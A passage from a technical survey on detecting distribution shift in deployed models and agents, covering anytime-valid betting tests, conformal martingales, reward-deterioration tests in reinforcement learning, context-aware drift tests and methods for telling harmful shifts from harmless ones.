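An anytime-valid test keeps its false-alarm guarantee no matter how often someone looks at the result. The usual way to build one is to imagine a bettor who bets that the data have changed. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and chooses a bet before each observation. Each bet must be fair, meaning that it leaves wealth the same on average if nothing has changed. Wealth rises or falls with each observation, and the bettor puts the new total into the next bet. The test raises an alarm when wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% level and 100 for a 1% level.

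Ville's inequality, from 1939, guarantees that without a shift, the chance of the bettor's wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α. For example, a bettor with α = 0.05 stops on reaching 20. Because every bet is fair, the bettor's average wealth over all unshifted streams cannot exceed the starting wealth of 1. If more than 5% of the streams reached 20, those streams alone would bring the average above 1.

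The factors that CUSUM used on the ward make a fair bet when 20% of patients are over 80, because the average factor is then 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1. If the share rises to 30% just as the betting starts, the bettor's wealth takes roughly 110 patients on average to reach 20. A bettor who wrongly expected the share to fall would lose money and miss the change, but the false-alarm guarantee would still hold.

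Being able to stop at any time also reduces power somewhat. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) describes this tradeoff between early stopping and overall power. On the ward, an ordinary 5% test planned for 155 patients would detect the rise about 90% of the time, compared with about 80% for the bettor within the same 155 patients. But the bettor can often stop earlier, and can continue after patient 155 if the evidence is still unclear.

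### Betting on ranks

The bettor on the ward knew that the original share was 20%. A conformal test martingale removes the need for such knowledge by betting on ranks. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, use it to decide when a model needs retraining. They first reduce each observation to a score s, such as its distance from the nearest training example. The conformal p-value of the newest observation is then the share of scores so far that are lower, with ties broken at random:

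pₙ = (number of sᵢ below sₙ + θₙ × number of sᵢ equal to sₙ) / n.

The counts include the newest observation, and θₙ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the observations are exchangeable, the newest score is equally likely to take any rank. The p-values are then independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the source distribution is. After a shift, they tend to cluster, for instance near 1 if the new scores are unusually high.

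Vovk and colleagues bet on such clusters with the function

f(p) = 1 + e(p − 0.5),

where e is −1, 0 or 1. With e = 1 the bettor gains from high p-values, with e = −1 from low ones, and with e = 0 the bettor sits out. The bet is fair because p averages 0.5 when nothing has changed, so f(p) averages 1. Since nobody knows which way the scores will move, a strategy called the Simple Jumper divides the initial wealth equally among the three bets. Before each observation, it takes 1% of the wealth in each bet and shares it out equally again.

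This function limits how fast the alarm can come. With e = −1, each observation multiplies wealth by at most 1.5, which happens when p is 0. Reaching 100 therefore takes at least 12 observations, however large the shift, since 1.5¹¹ is only about 86. The Simple Jumper needs at least 15, because it starts with only a third of its wealth on the right bet. Steeper functions can be much faster. One that Bhattacharyya and Ramdas use, f(p) = 0.15 p^(−0.85), multiplies wealth by about 7.5 when p is 0.01, so three such observations are enough, but it loses 85% of the wealth when p is 1.

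The choice of score can matter more than the bet. Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines, then ran the monitor on 1,000 more white wines followed by 1,000 red ones. They applied CUSUM to the bettor's wealth, with an alarm threshold of 10,000. When the score was the distance to the nearest training wine, the alarm came after a median of 29 red wines. Under the 1.5-fold limit, the fastest possible alarm would take about 23. The median was 55 when the score was a neural network's prediction error, and 721 when it was the absolute error of a support vector model. With the support vector score, the monitor never detected the change in at least a quarter of runs. Unlike the distance, prediction errors also require labels.

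A score that learns from the stream can break the guarantee. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give the example of a score that is 0 for every observation seen before and 1 for anything new. The newest observation then always ranks highest, and the p-values approach 1 even though nothing has changed. A network that keeps training on the stream could cause a milder version of this by giving familiar inputs lower scores. Their method learns only from earlier ranks, which keeps the p-values uniform.

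Conformal martingales react to any loss of exchangeability, including a harmless daily cycle. Vovk and colleagues suggest adding new observations in shuffled batches so that the order within a batch doesn't matter. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) reweights the p-values so that mild input shifts need not cause an alarm.

### Why a long quiet period slows detection

In a fair game, average wealth stays at 1, but typical wealth shrinks. A gain of 50% followed by a loss of 50% turns 1 into 0.75. A few very lucky streams keep the average up while almost all the others lose. In simulations by Vovk and colleagues, the Simple Jumper's median wealth after a million unshifted observations was 10⁻¹⁷²⁰. If the data then changed, wealth would have to grow by 1,722 factors of ten to reach 100. At 1.5-fold per observation, that would take nearly 10,000 observations even for a gross shift. (A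 simple program fails earlier, because after just under 200,000 observations wealth becomes too small for the computer to store.)

CUSUM avoids this by raising an alarm when wealth has grown c-fold since any earlier moment. The related Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the growth since every earlier moment instead of taking the largest. With a threshold of 400,000, CUSUM raised a false alarm in 0.8% of simulated runs of a million observations. At that threshold, a very large shift could in principle trigger an alarm after about 32 observations, however late it came. For changes that come earlier, Vovk and colleagues suggest a lower threshold of four times the number of observations so far, which gave almost the same false-alarm rate over a million observations.

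On the wines, CUSUM offered almost no advantage over waiting for wealth to reach 100, because the quiet period was short. After 1,000 white wines, the Simple Jumper's typical wealth was about 0.02, so it had to grow about 5,000-fold to reach 100. That is not very different from the 10,000-fold growth CUSUM required.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that a standard conformal martingale's delay in detecting a change can grow in proportion to the time before the change. In one of their examples, when that time is long, the delay is at least about 9% of it, so detecting a change after a million observations would take at least about 90,000 more.

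CUSUM doesn't always solve the problem when a bettor spreads wealth over several bets. During a quiet period, cautious bets lose more slowly than bold ones, so nearly all the remaining wealth ends up in the most cautious bet. If a change then favours a bold bet, that bet has almost no wealth left. Measuring growth from a later moment doesn't help, because the wealth is still divided unevenly. The Simple Jumper limits this imbalance by moving 1% of its wealth at each step, so every bet always has at least 1/300 of the total.

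A more general remedy is to start a new bettor at every observation, with wealth 1 and the original division among bets. Shin and colleagues call the resulting statistic an e-detector. If nothing has changed, each bettor's wealth averages 1, so the total wealth of n bettors averages n. The total therefore takes at least c observations on average to reach c, which gives the long average run before a false alarm. To bound the chance of any false alarm instead, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give the bettors starting weights that add up to 1. In one of their simulations, restarting cut the median delay by a factor of about 350 for the changes that came latest.

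Restarted bets can work with very weak assumptions. Shin and colleagues applied them to the winning and losing margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, assuming only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the team's average margin had been −1 or worse. The method guaranteed an average of at least 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons, before a false alarm. It detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

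Bhattacharyya and Ramdas combine restarts with a score that learns from earlier ranks. They prove that, for late changes, the delay of their detector is approximately

log(average run length) / D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target distribution from the source distribution. No detector with the same guarantee can do better in the limit. Calculation is the main drawback. At observation t, their published algorithm updates about t²/2 separate bets, which is 50 million at observation 10,000. A single fixed bet needs only one update per observation, because both CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts then have simple recursive formulas.

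Restarting can't help if the change comes too early. If only the first observation came from the source distribution, the whole stream would look as if it had come from the target distribution. Vovk and colleagues therefore begin the stream with stored source data. Even then, the new data gradually look less unusual as they join the pool used for ranking. In some of the wine experiments, the bettor's wealth stopped growing after several hundred red wines, so if the alarm has not sounded by then, it may never sound.

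### Backward confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of ranges, one calculated after each observation. With probability at least 1 − α, all of them contain the true value, such as the average of a score. In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) calculate one sequence forwards from the first observation and another backwards from the newest. If nothing has changed, both should contain the same true value. After a change, the forward sequence has already settled near the old value, while the backward sequence settles near the new one. The detector raises an alarm as soon as a range from one sequence fails to overlap a range from the other.

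The average run length is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2, or about 498 observations for α = 0.001. If there are enough observations before the change to estimate the old value, the bound on the average delay doesn't depend on when the change happens. With the forward sequence alone, the bound grows roughly with the square root of the time before the change, because the new observations are averaged with all the old ones. In a trial where the mean of a normal distribution moved by 0.4 standard deviations after observation 800, the detector raised an alarm at observation 1,264.

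The same method works for a whole distribution, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, and for the MMD between two streams. Halving the size of the change again makes the delay about four times as long. An operator can also estimate when the change happened by finding when the two sequences are furthest apart. The MMD version's total computation grows with the cube of the number of observations, but recalculating the backward sequence less often reduces it.

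### Betting with kernels and classifiers

Two-sample tests can also become betting games. In a method that Pandeva, Forré and colleagues (2023) describe in *Deep anytime-valid hypothesis testing*, the bettor receives pairs, each with one reference input x and one new input y, and wealth W changes by the rule

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × (1 + λₜ (gₜ(xₜ) − gₜ(yₜ))).

The function g gives each input a value between −½ and ½, and λ, which lies between −1 and 1, sets the size of the bet. The bettor chooses both before seeing the pair. If x and y come from the same distribution, g(x) − g(y) averages zero, so the bet is fair. The function g can come from MMD, as an estimate of where the two distributions differ most, or from a domain classifier.

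Pandeva and colleagues train a neural network to make wealth grow as fast as possible on past batches. They use it to bet on the next batch, then add that batch to the training data. Each input is used first for testing and later for training, so the method does not have to reserve half the data for training as an ordinary domain classifier does. Wealth can at most double with each pair, so an alarm at the 5% level takes at least five pairs.

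The method tests whether two streams differ, not when one of them changed, so a long period without change can also delay detection. Most of the network's training pairs will then show no difference, and the network will probably learn slowly from the first pairs that do. Restarting the bet and the training at intervals would help.

A stored reference sample also runs out, because each new input needs a fresh reference input. With 10,000 stored inputs, the game ends after 10,000 rounds. Reusing them would break the guarantee because the bettor has already seen them. A developer who can still run an earlier version of a model can generate new reference outputs instead, as Richter, He and colleagues (2024) do in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*.

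## Correlated and self-caused changes in an agent's data

Each step of an agent's episode begins where the last one ended, so the steps are not independent draws from a distribution. If a warehouse robot is in aisle 12 now, its camera will still show aisle 12 a tenth of a second later. The agent also chooses where to go, so its own actions can change its data even if nothing around it has changed.

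### How much evidence an episode contains

Suppose a monitor records one number at each step, such as the robot's speed, and r is the correlation between neighbouring steps. In the simplest model, the correlation fades by the same factor with each further step, so numbers k steps apart have a correlation of rᵏ. For a long run of n steps, the variance of the average is then about

(σ²/n) × (1 + 2r + 2r² + 2r³ + …) = (σ²/n) × (1 + r)/(1 − r),

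where σ is the standard deviation of a single step. Independent samples would give σ²/n. The run therefore determines the average only as precisely as a smaller number of independent samples, called the effective sample size:

n (1 − r)/(1 + r).

With r = 0.95, 1,000 steps carry the information of about 26 independent ones. With r = 0.99, they carry that of about five.

A test that treats 1,000 such steps as independent samples underestimates the standard error of their average by a factor of about 6.2. At the 5% level, it raises an alarm when the average is at least 1.96 estimated standard errors from the reference average, which is only 0.31 true standard errors. If the reference average is known exactly, the test raises a false alarm on about 75% of unshifted batches. Collecting more steps doesn't help, because the true and estimated standard errors shrink together. With 100,000 steps,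 the false-alarm rate is still about 75%. A permutation test that shuffles individual steps has the same problem.

Real episodes can be more complicated than this model. HalfCheetah is a standard simulation in which an agent makes a two-dimensional cheetah run as fast as possible and receives a score, called a reward, at every step. Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, found correlations between HalfCheetah rewards that lasted for hundreds of steps. These correlations depended on the point in the episode as well as on the distance between the steps, so no single r describes them. The variance of the rewards also changed during the episode. A window with more beginnings of episodes than endings can therefore look shifted even when nothing has changed.

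### Whole episodes as samples

If episodes are independent of one another, a developer can make the test valid again by reducing each episode to one short list of numbers and counting it as one sample. This delays detection. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which needed 76 samples for roughly even odds of detecting a gap of 0.2, now needs 76 episodes, which take almost 13 hours if each lasts ten minutes.

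The delay is shorter when a shift pushes every step in the same direction, because averaging over the episode removes much of the noise. With 1,000 steps and r = 0.95, an episode's average has a standard deviation of about 0.2σ. A fall of 0.2σ at every step lowers that average by one standard deviation, which a one-sided 5% test detects about 90% of the time with nine episodes. But the test can't raise an alarm before the first episode ends, and a plain average weights quiet and noisy steps equally.

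### Weighting the steps of an episode

Greenberg and Mannor also rely on independent episodes, but their test uses the structure within each one. They treat an episode of T rewards as a single point with T coordinates. From reference episodes, they estimate the average reward at each step and the covariance matrix Σ, which contains the variance at each step and the covariance of every pair of steps. The agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, stays fixed. The test then checks whether recent rewards X are too low, using the statistic

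s = 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ X,

where 1 is a column of ones. This is a weighted sum of the rewards, and the weight of each step is the sum of its row in the inverse of Σ. Noisy steps get small weights, and steps that nearly duplicate each other share theirs. For example, if three steps have a variance of 1, the first two have a correlation of 0.9 and the third is independent, the weights are 0.53, 0.53 and 1.

The gain from weighting can be large. Suppose an episode has two independent steps whose rewards have variances of 1 and 100, and a fault lowers both rewards by 1. The plain sum falls by 2, but its standard deviation is about 10, so the fall is only about 0.2 standard deviations. The weighted sum, which multiplies the second reward by 0.01, falls by about one standard deviation, so it needs about one twenty-fifth as many episodes for the same power. Using the first reward alone would also be better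 than using the plain sum, since that reward falls by one standard deviation.

Something similar happened in HalfCheetah, where later parts of the episode were noisier. In some scenarios, standard tests did better with the first 100 steps than with all 1,000, or even than with ten full episodes.

Greenberg and Mannor prove that if the rewards follow a multivariate normal distribution and the fault lowers them all by the same amount, no test with the same false-alarm rate has more power than the weighted test, whatever the size of the drop. Without normality, the weighted test is still at least as powerful as the plain average in the limit of many episodes. Many faults affect only part of an episode, so they add a partial test, which subtracts the reference averages, multiplies by Σ⁻¹ and sums only the lowest values (the lowest 90% in the experiments).

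### Setting the threshold with resampled episodes

The HalfCheetah monitor ran 40 times per episode for 50 episodes and tested both a short and a long window of recent data each time, for a total of 4,000 tests. A Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.00125%, which is much too strict because neighbouring tests share most of their data.

Greenberg and Mannor set the threshold with a bootstrap, which resamples recorded data. They draw whole episodes at random from the reference set, with replacement, and join them into an artificial run. Keeping the episodes whole preserves the correlations within them. They then perform every test the monitor would perform on that run, including those that end partway through an episode, and record the smallest p-value. After many artificial runs, they choose the threshold so that 5% of these smallest p-values fall below it. The calculation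 took about 30 minutes on one processor core for each environment and test, and is needed only once, before deployment.

This guarantee covers a run of fixed length. If the chance of a false alarm is 5% per 50 episodes, it rises to roughly 40% over 500 episodes. Anytime-valid tests don't need a fixed length. If more than 5% of the artificial runs reach the smallest p-value that the resampling allows, the bootstrap sets a threshold that no result can beat, and the monitor can never raise an alarm. Using more resamples fixes this.

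### Three simulated agents

Greenberg and Mannor trained an agent in each of three simulated environments, recorded reference episodes, and then changed the environment without retraining the agent. They made 100 runs for each change.

| Environment | Steps per episode | Reference episodes | Episodes per run | Tests per episode | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (hold a pole upright) | 200 | 3,000 | 30 | 20 | Control cost, noise in the actions, pole length, pole mass |
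| HalfCheetah (run fast) | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 40 | Control cost, mass, gravity |
| Humanoid (walk without falling) | 200 | 5,000 | 30 | 10 | Control cost, leg size |

False-alarm rates were close to the intended 5% for all the tests, although the rewards were neither independent nor normal. The new tests detected the increases in control cost, a penalty for using force, in every run in all three environments, usually within a few episodes. They detected added noise in Pendulum equally well. The plain average, CUSUM and Hotelling's test (a standard test for a change in the mean of several variables) had very poor detection rates on these changes. In Pendulum, the plain average failed to detect a deterioration even when the control cost tripled. In HalfCheetah, the short window quickly detected a 30% increase in control cost, but detecting a 10% increase required the long window.

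A higher control cost suits the weighted test because it lowers rewards throughout the episode, much as the theorem assumes. Changes to Pendulum's pole were harder for the test because the variance there can differ by a factor of 100,000 between steps, so a few quiet steps receive nearly all the weight. With a longer pole, some rewards fell, but those at the heavily weighted steps rose slightly, and the weighted test failed. The partial test worked for stronger gravity in HalfCheetah but not for Pendulum, where the weights were too extreme. With a shorter pole, the heavily weighted rewards fell while the average reward rose, so the test could raise an alarm without any loss of total reward. Greenberg and Mannor regard this as useful early warning.

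Their solution is a mixed test that runs the plain average, Hotelling's test and the partial test in parallel, and uses the bootstrap to set a common threshold. (An appendix describes the mix without Hotelling's test.) The mixed test never performed much worse than any of its components, and it was the only test that worked in all the scenarios. It is therefore a better choice than the theoretically optimal test for a developer who doesn't know what might go wrong.

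The method needs many reference episodes to estimate Σ. For HalfCheetah, Greenberg and Mannor averaged the rewards over blocks of 25 steps, which reduced the number of distinct entries in Σ from 500,500 to 820. With these blocks, 300 reference episodes were enough to set the false-alarm rate reliably, and 3,000 worked about as well as 10,000. A simulator can produce 300 episodes quickly, but a robot with ten-minute episodes would take 50 hours to collect them.

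The method also needs rewards, and in deployment there may be nobody to score each step. The same calculation works for any number recorded at every step, such as the agent's confidence in its chosen action. But the weighted test checks for a lower average, so it can miss a shift that changes only the spread.

Greenberg names two main assumptions in a summary of the work for general readers. The episodes must be independent draws from one distribution, and the reference set must come from a period when the agent worked properly. The first assumption fails if tasks vary with the time of day or if the agent carries memories from one episode into the next.

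### Changes that come from the agent or its tasks

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists five sources of shift in an agent's data. A delivery robot might start its rounds from a new depot (initial state) or have a dirty camera (observation). A software fault might change the actions it carries out (policy implementation), or a wet floor might lengthen its braking distance (dynamics). Its owner might also penalise late deliveries more heavily (reward).

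An ordinary policy update changes the data too, even if none of these five has changed, because the new policy leads the agent to different places. A formula that Wibowo and colleagues take from earlier work separates the policy from the dynamics. For a path of states s and actions a with a given start, the probability after a change divided by the probability before it is the product, over all steps, of

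[q(s′ | s, a) / p(s′ | s, a)] × [π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)].

Here s′ is the next state, p and q describe how the world responded before and after the change, and π_old and π_new are the two policies. If only the policy has changed, the first factor is always 1, but small differences in the second factor multiply over the steps of an episode. If the new policy is 1% more likely to take each action on a path of 500 steps, the whole path becomes about 145 times as likely. A test on whole episodes may therefore detect an update that is very hard to detect at any single step.

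The simplest remedy is to run the updated agent under conditions known to be sound and record a new reference set. A developer who knows both policies could instead reweight the old episodes by the second factor. That works only for small updates or short episodes, because a few episodes would carry nearly all the weight if factors were as large as 145.

Wibowo and colleagues consider it an open problem to tell from the recorded data alone which source changed. None of the selected studies they mapped had tested a method against a change in observation or policy implementation.

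### Tests that allow for context

Suppose a customer-service agent handles mostly refunds on Mondays and mostly bookings on Fridays, and its reference set covers the whole week. An ordinary two-sample test will report a shift every Monday once the batches are large enough. The test in *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) lets the developer name a context that may change freely, such as the type of task, and reports a shift only if the data have changed in a way that the context does not explain.

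The statistic is a modified MMD. The test sets aside some of the contexts in the batch, for example a quarter. For each one, it calculates an MMD that gives significant weight only to samples with similar contexts, then averages the results. It therefore compares refunds with refunds, and contexts that are common in the batch contribute most to the average.

Ordinary shuffling would give the wrong threshold. Suppose the reference set has 500 refund episodes and 500 booking episodes, while the batch has 90 refunds and 10 bookings. Shuffled batches would contain about 54 refunds and 46 bookings, so the real batch would differ from them because of its mix alone. Cobb and Van Looveren instead train a classifier to estimate the probability that a sample with a given context belongs to the batch. Here, the probability is 90/590, or 15%, for refunds and 10/510, or 2%, for bookings. They reassign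 each episode at random with these probabilities, so every artificial batch has about 90 refunds and 10 bookings.

In simulations, even a slightly narrower range of contexts pushed the false-alarm rate of ordinary tests far from the intended rate, while the new test stayed at that rate. A simpler method, which selects reference data to match the contexts in the batch, also did well on the easiest problem but failed on ImageNet photographs, where the context was a model's predictions over six groups of classes. The new test was also more powerful than ordinary MMD when only one or two of the six groups had changed, and about equally powerful when three or more had.

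With an agent, the test still needs one sample per episode, because it assumes that samples are independent once their contexts are known. It also can't be used to check a kind of task that is absent from the reference set. The choice of context can make a fault harder to detect. For example, if the context is episode length and a fault makes the agent repeat itself, the test will compare the long faulty episodes with long reference episodes.

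A developer could also test the next state for distribution shift, using the current state and action as the context. This would distinguish a change in how the world responds from a change in the agent's policy, but steps from the same episode would again violate the independence assumption.

### Comparing the paths an agent takes

The sequence of states an agent visits can reveal a change even when nobody records rewards. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (Lee and Shim, 2025) treats an episode as a string of visited states and measures its distance from a reference path. One of its ten measures, the Levenshtein distance, is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. The path A, C, D is at distance 1 from A, B, C, D because inserting B makes them match.

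They tested this in a maze of 25 squares, where each move succeeds with 80% probability and otherwise slips sideways. They added four levels of random noise to these probabilities and tested each level under two policies, one with fixed actions and one with random actions, for a total of eight changes. They generated 1,000 episodes for each setting and compared the average distances with a t-test. Three of the ten measures detected all eight changes, and the weakest missed three. None raised a false alarm in the ten unshifted comparisons counted in the paper for each measure. This is limited evidence, because a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise no false alarms in ten independent comparisons about 60% of the time.

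The distance did not measure how large a change was. Under the fixed-action policy, the average Levenshtein distance was 2.65 without noise and 2.75, 2.19, 3.05 and 2.73 as the noise increased.

The p-values are also too small, because Lee and Shim take several overlapping distances from each episode, one for each state on the best path, and the t-test treats them all as independent. For the weakest noise, the Levenshtein distance gave a p-value of 0.0003, which implies about 6,600 distances in each group. With one independent distance per episode and the same averages and spread, the p-value would be about 0.16. Shuffling whole episodes between the groups would avoid this error.

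In a second experiment, Lee and Shim increased gravity in seven steps in a task where an agent balances a pole on a cart. Two of the measures detected every increase, but the Levenshtein distance detected only three. Lee and Shim trained a new agent for each level of gravity, so the policy and the environment changed together. The experiment therefore can't show how well the method would detect a change in gravity if the agent stayed the same.

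With agents built on language models, the path includes written reasoning. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps approving 73% of credit applications but starts doing so for different reasons. A test on its decisions would miss this change. The paper proposes converting the agent's reasoning into embeddings and monitoring their distribution. It describes the result as a proxy, because stable written reasoning does not prove that the hidden reasoning is unchanged.

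*Insights Generator* (2026) describes a diagnostic tool that compares groups of recorded runs by language-model agents. It does not test for drift, but it too counts whole runs. Its instructions forbid generalising from fewer than 20 runs and reserve high confidence for more than 100. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on one number per run, with a large reference set, has a threshold of about 0.30 with 20 runs and 0.14 with 100, so 20 runs are enough to detect only a very large change. Running many copies of an agent in parallel collects runs faster, but if they all depend on the same website and it fails for an hour, their runs are no longer independent.

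## Separating harmful shifts from harmless ones

A two-sample test can show that the data have changed, but whoever runs a model usually wants to know whether it now works less well. Rabanser and colleagues detected two shifts that did no harm. One was between MNIST's own training and test images, whose sixes have slightly different shapes. The other was in COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects from all sides, where they used views from 0° to 175° as source data and views from 180° to 355° as target data. Their tests found no shift when the researchers shuffled all the views at random. The new angles did not reduce the classifier's accuracy, so retraining it would have been unnecessary.

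Developers therefore need a way to judge harm, and their options depend on what they can observe after deployment.

### Labelling the inputs that look newest

Rabanser and colleagues propose a check that needs only a few labels. A domain classifier estimates the probability that each new input comes from the deployment data rather than the source data. The developer asks an expert to label the inputs with the highest probabilities, then measures the deployed model's accuracy on them. If this accuracy is much lower than the accuracy on source data, the shift is probably harmful. The developer chooses how large a drop matters.

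The check classed the MNIST split as harmless. When the team rotated, moved and enlarged MNIST images, the model's accuracy fell well below its source accuracy, both on the top-ranked images and on the whole batch. The team reports that the number of labels could be 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the batch, or 10 to 100 labels for 10,000 images. With 50 labels and a true accuracy of 90%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the check can reveal a large fall but not a small one.

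The top-ranked inputs are not a random sample, so the model's accuracy on them can differ from its accuracy on the whole batch. Suppose a tenth of a hospital's X-rays come from a new scanner, and a classifier is right on 60% of these and 95% of the rest. The domain classifier will probably rank the new scanner's images first, so the check will give an accuracy of about 60%, although accuracy on the whole batch is 91.5%. The check can also overestimate accuracy. If some new images have a printed border that makes them easy to recognise as new but no harder to diagnose, they may rank above less conspicuous images on which the model fails and keep those out of the check.

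### Training classifiers to disagree

Without labels for the new data, a developer can still look for signs that the model's answers have become unreliable. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) describes a test for this called Detectron. Equally good classifiers of the same type must give roughly the same answer on inputs where the training data determine it, but they can disagree on other inputs, where the deployed model's answer is partly a guess.

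Detectron starts with a copy of the deployed classifier and continues to train it with two goals. On the source training data, the copy should still give the correct labels. On the batch, it should give any label except the one that the deployed classifier gives. The loss for a batch input x is

−(1/(C − 1)) Σ log g_c(x),

where C is the number of classes, g_c(x) is the probability that the copy assigns to class c, and the sum leaves out the deployed classifier's choice. With two classes, this amounts to training on the opposite label. A weight of 1/(k + 1) multiplies the loss, where k is the batch size. The reasoning is that disagreeing on the whole batch should be worth less than one more correct answer on the source data. Training also stops if accuracy on held-out source data falls by more than five percentage points.

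Detectron then removes the inputs on which the copy disagrees with the deployed classifier and trains another copy on the rest, up to five copies in total. The test statistic is the share of the batch on which at least one copy disagrees with the deployed classifier.

A flexible network can learn to disagree even on ordinary inputs by memorising them. To allow for this, the developer runs the same procedure 100 times on fresh source samples the same size as the batch and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the results. This keeps false alarms at about 5% without splitting the batch. Because the threshold is estimated from 100 runs, the real false-alarm rate could easily be 3% or 7%.

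A second version of the test averages the probabilities from the deployed classifier and all the copies. It then computes the entropy of the average, which measures how evenly it is spread over the classes, and compares the entropies with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, using the same kind of calibration.

Ginsberg and colleagues tested three natural shifts, using 100 random batches of each size for each shift. CIFAR-10.1 lowered their photograph classifier's accuracy from 87% to 77%. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue scans, moving to a new hospital lowered a cancer classifier's accuracy from 93% to 81%. In the third shift, between heart patients in different countries, the probability that the model ranked a randomly chosen ill patient above a healthy one fell from 88% to 70%. The table gives the percentage of batches in which each test detected the shift.

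| Shift | Batch size | Detectron (disagreement) | Detectron (entropy) | Best competing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 37 | 35 | 33 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 20 | 54 | 56 | 52 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 83 | 92 | 74 |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 97 | 97 | 42 |
| Camelyon17 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 62 |
| Camelyon17 | 50 | 96 | 100 | 89 |
| Heart disease | 10 | 24 | 45 | 15 |
| Heart disease | 20 | 57 | 88 | 51 |
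| Heart disease | 50 | 82 | 100 | 98 |

The advantage is very large on Camelyon17, but on CIFAR-10.1 with ten images it is within the margin of error, since each rate has a standard error of up to five points. The best competitor also changed between rows, so a developer who had to pick one alternative beforehand would probably have done worse than the last column shows. Tests on softmax outputs, for instance, detected 16% of the Camelyon17 batches of ten and 12% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches of 50.

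All three of these shifts were harmful, so the comparison shows that Detectron detects harmful shifts from few samples, but not that it avoids flagging harmless ones. The CIFAR-10.1 results give some indirect evidence that it does, because the inputs on which the copies disagreed first tended to be ones that the deployed classifier got wrong. Ginsberg and colleagues also show that a model can be reliable beyond its training data. They trained a network on digits rotated by 0°, 20°, 40°, 60° and 80°, and it was almost equally accurate at every tested angle from −5° to 85°. A test for harm should not flag a shift to 70°, though an ordinary two-sample test would.

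Disagreement is still only a proxy for error. The deployed classifier may classify an input correctly even if an equally good classifier could have labelled it differently, and Detectron would then count a harmless change as harmful. Like any test on unlabelled data, it also misses a concept shift that leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged.

Detectron's sensitivity also depends on the type of model. Suppose the true boundary between two classes is curved, but the developer uses classifiers that can only draw straight lines. Very few straight lines fit the training data well, so the copies cannot disagree much anywhere, and Detectron may miss a harmful shift. With very flexible classifiers, the copies can disagree just outside the training data, and even a small shift may raise an alarm. Training the copies for too long makes the test useless because they end up disagreeing on every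 input in both the batch and the source samples. Ginsberg and colleagues suggest stopping training when disagreement on source samples is about 50%.

With five copies per run, calibration can require training 500 classifiers for each batch size, though the developer can do this before deployment. Each new batch then needs up to five more. This takes little compute for the heart-disease model, which trains in less than five seconds, but a lot for a large network. Starting from the deployed weights reduces the training needed. In one experiment with 100 photographs, ten training steps were enough to separate shifted from unshifted batches almost perfectly. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (Saragih, Cao and Balaji, 2025) generates network weights directly with a generative model, and reports that this detects harmful covariate shifts better than the closest comparable method.

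### Tracking errors with true labels

If true labels arrive after the model has made its predictions, a developer can measure harm directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, change the null hypothesis from "the distribution is the same" to

R_T ≤ R_S + ε.

R_S and R_T are the model's risk, or average loss (such as its error rate), on source and target data. The tolerance ε is the largest increase in risk the developer will accept. An alarm about a real but harmless shift now counts as a false alarm.

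The monitor calculates an upper bound U on the source risk once, from stored labelled data. After each new label, it recalculates a lower bound L on the target risk and raises an alarm when L exceeds U + ε. L comes from a confidence sequence, so it remains valid however often the developer checks it. If U and L each have an error probability of 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The loss must have a known maximum, but the method needs no assumption about the kind of shift.

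The two bounds make the monitor conservative. In one of the paper's simulations, 1,000 labelled source examples put U about 2.5 percentage points above the measured source error. If that error was 10% and the tolerance is 5 points, L must rise above 17.5% to trigger the alarm. A model whose error has risen to 16% has exceeded the tolerance but will probably never trigger it. If the error has risen to 25%, even an ordinary lower bound that the developer checks only once would need about 130 labels to rise above 17.5%, and a bound that stays valid at every step needs more.

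Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the method on corrupted MNIST digits, using a small network trained on clean ones. They counted a shift as harmful if it raised the error by more than 10 percentage points. Of the corruptions shown, which included blurring the digits and drawing zigzags over them, only moving the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, though to a human eye this is arguably the mildest change. In a second experiment they added three levels of fog to CIFAR-10 photographs. The model gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and fog counted as harmful if it lowered the share of sets containing the right label by more than 5 percentage points. Only the thickest fog consistently did so, and fog did less harm when the model gave larger sets. The same shift can therefore be harmful to one model and harmless to another, so nobody can judge harm from the inputs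 alone.

For data that keep drifting, the monitor tracks the average risk since monitoring began, so later changes take longer to detect. If the error is 10% for 1,000 predictions and then jumps to 30%, the average reaches 17.5% after another 600 predictions. If the jump comes after 10,000 predictions instead, reaching 17.5% takes another 6,000. As with test martingales, restarting the test at every step shortens this delay, but the test then guarantees only a long average time before a false alarm.

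The labels also have to be representative. If a hospital learns the true diagnosis only for patients the model refers to a specialist, the monitor will never count the ill patients the model sent home.

### Making a few labels go further

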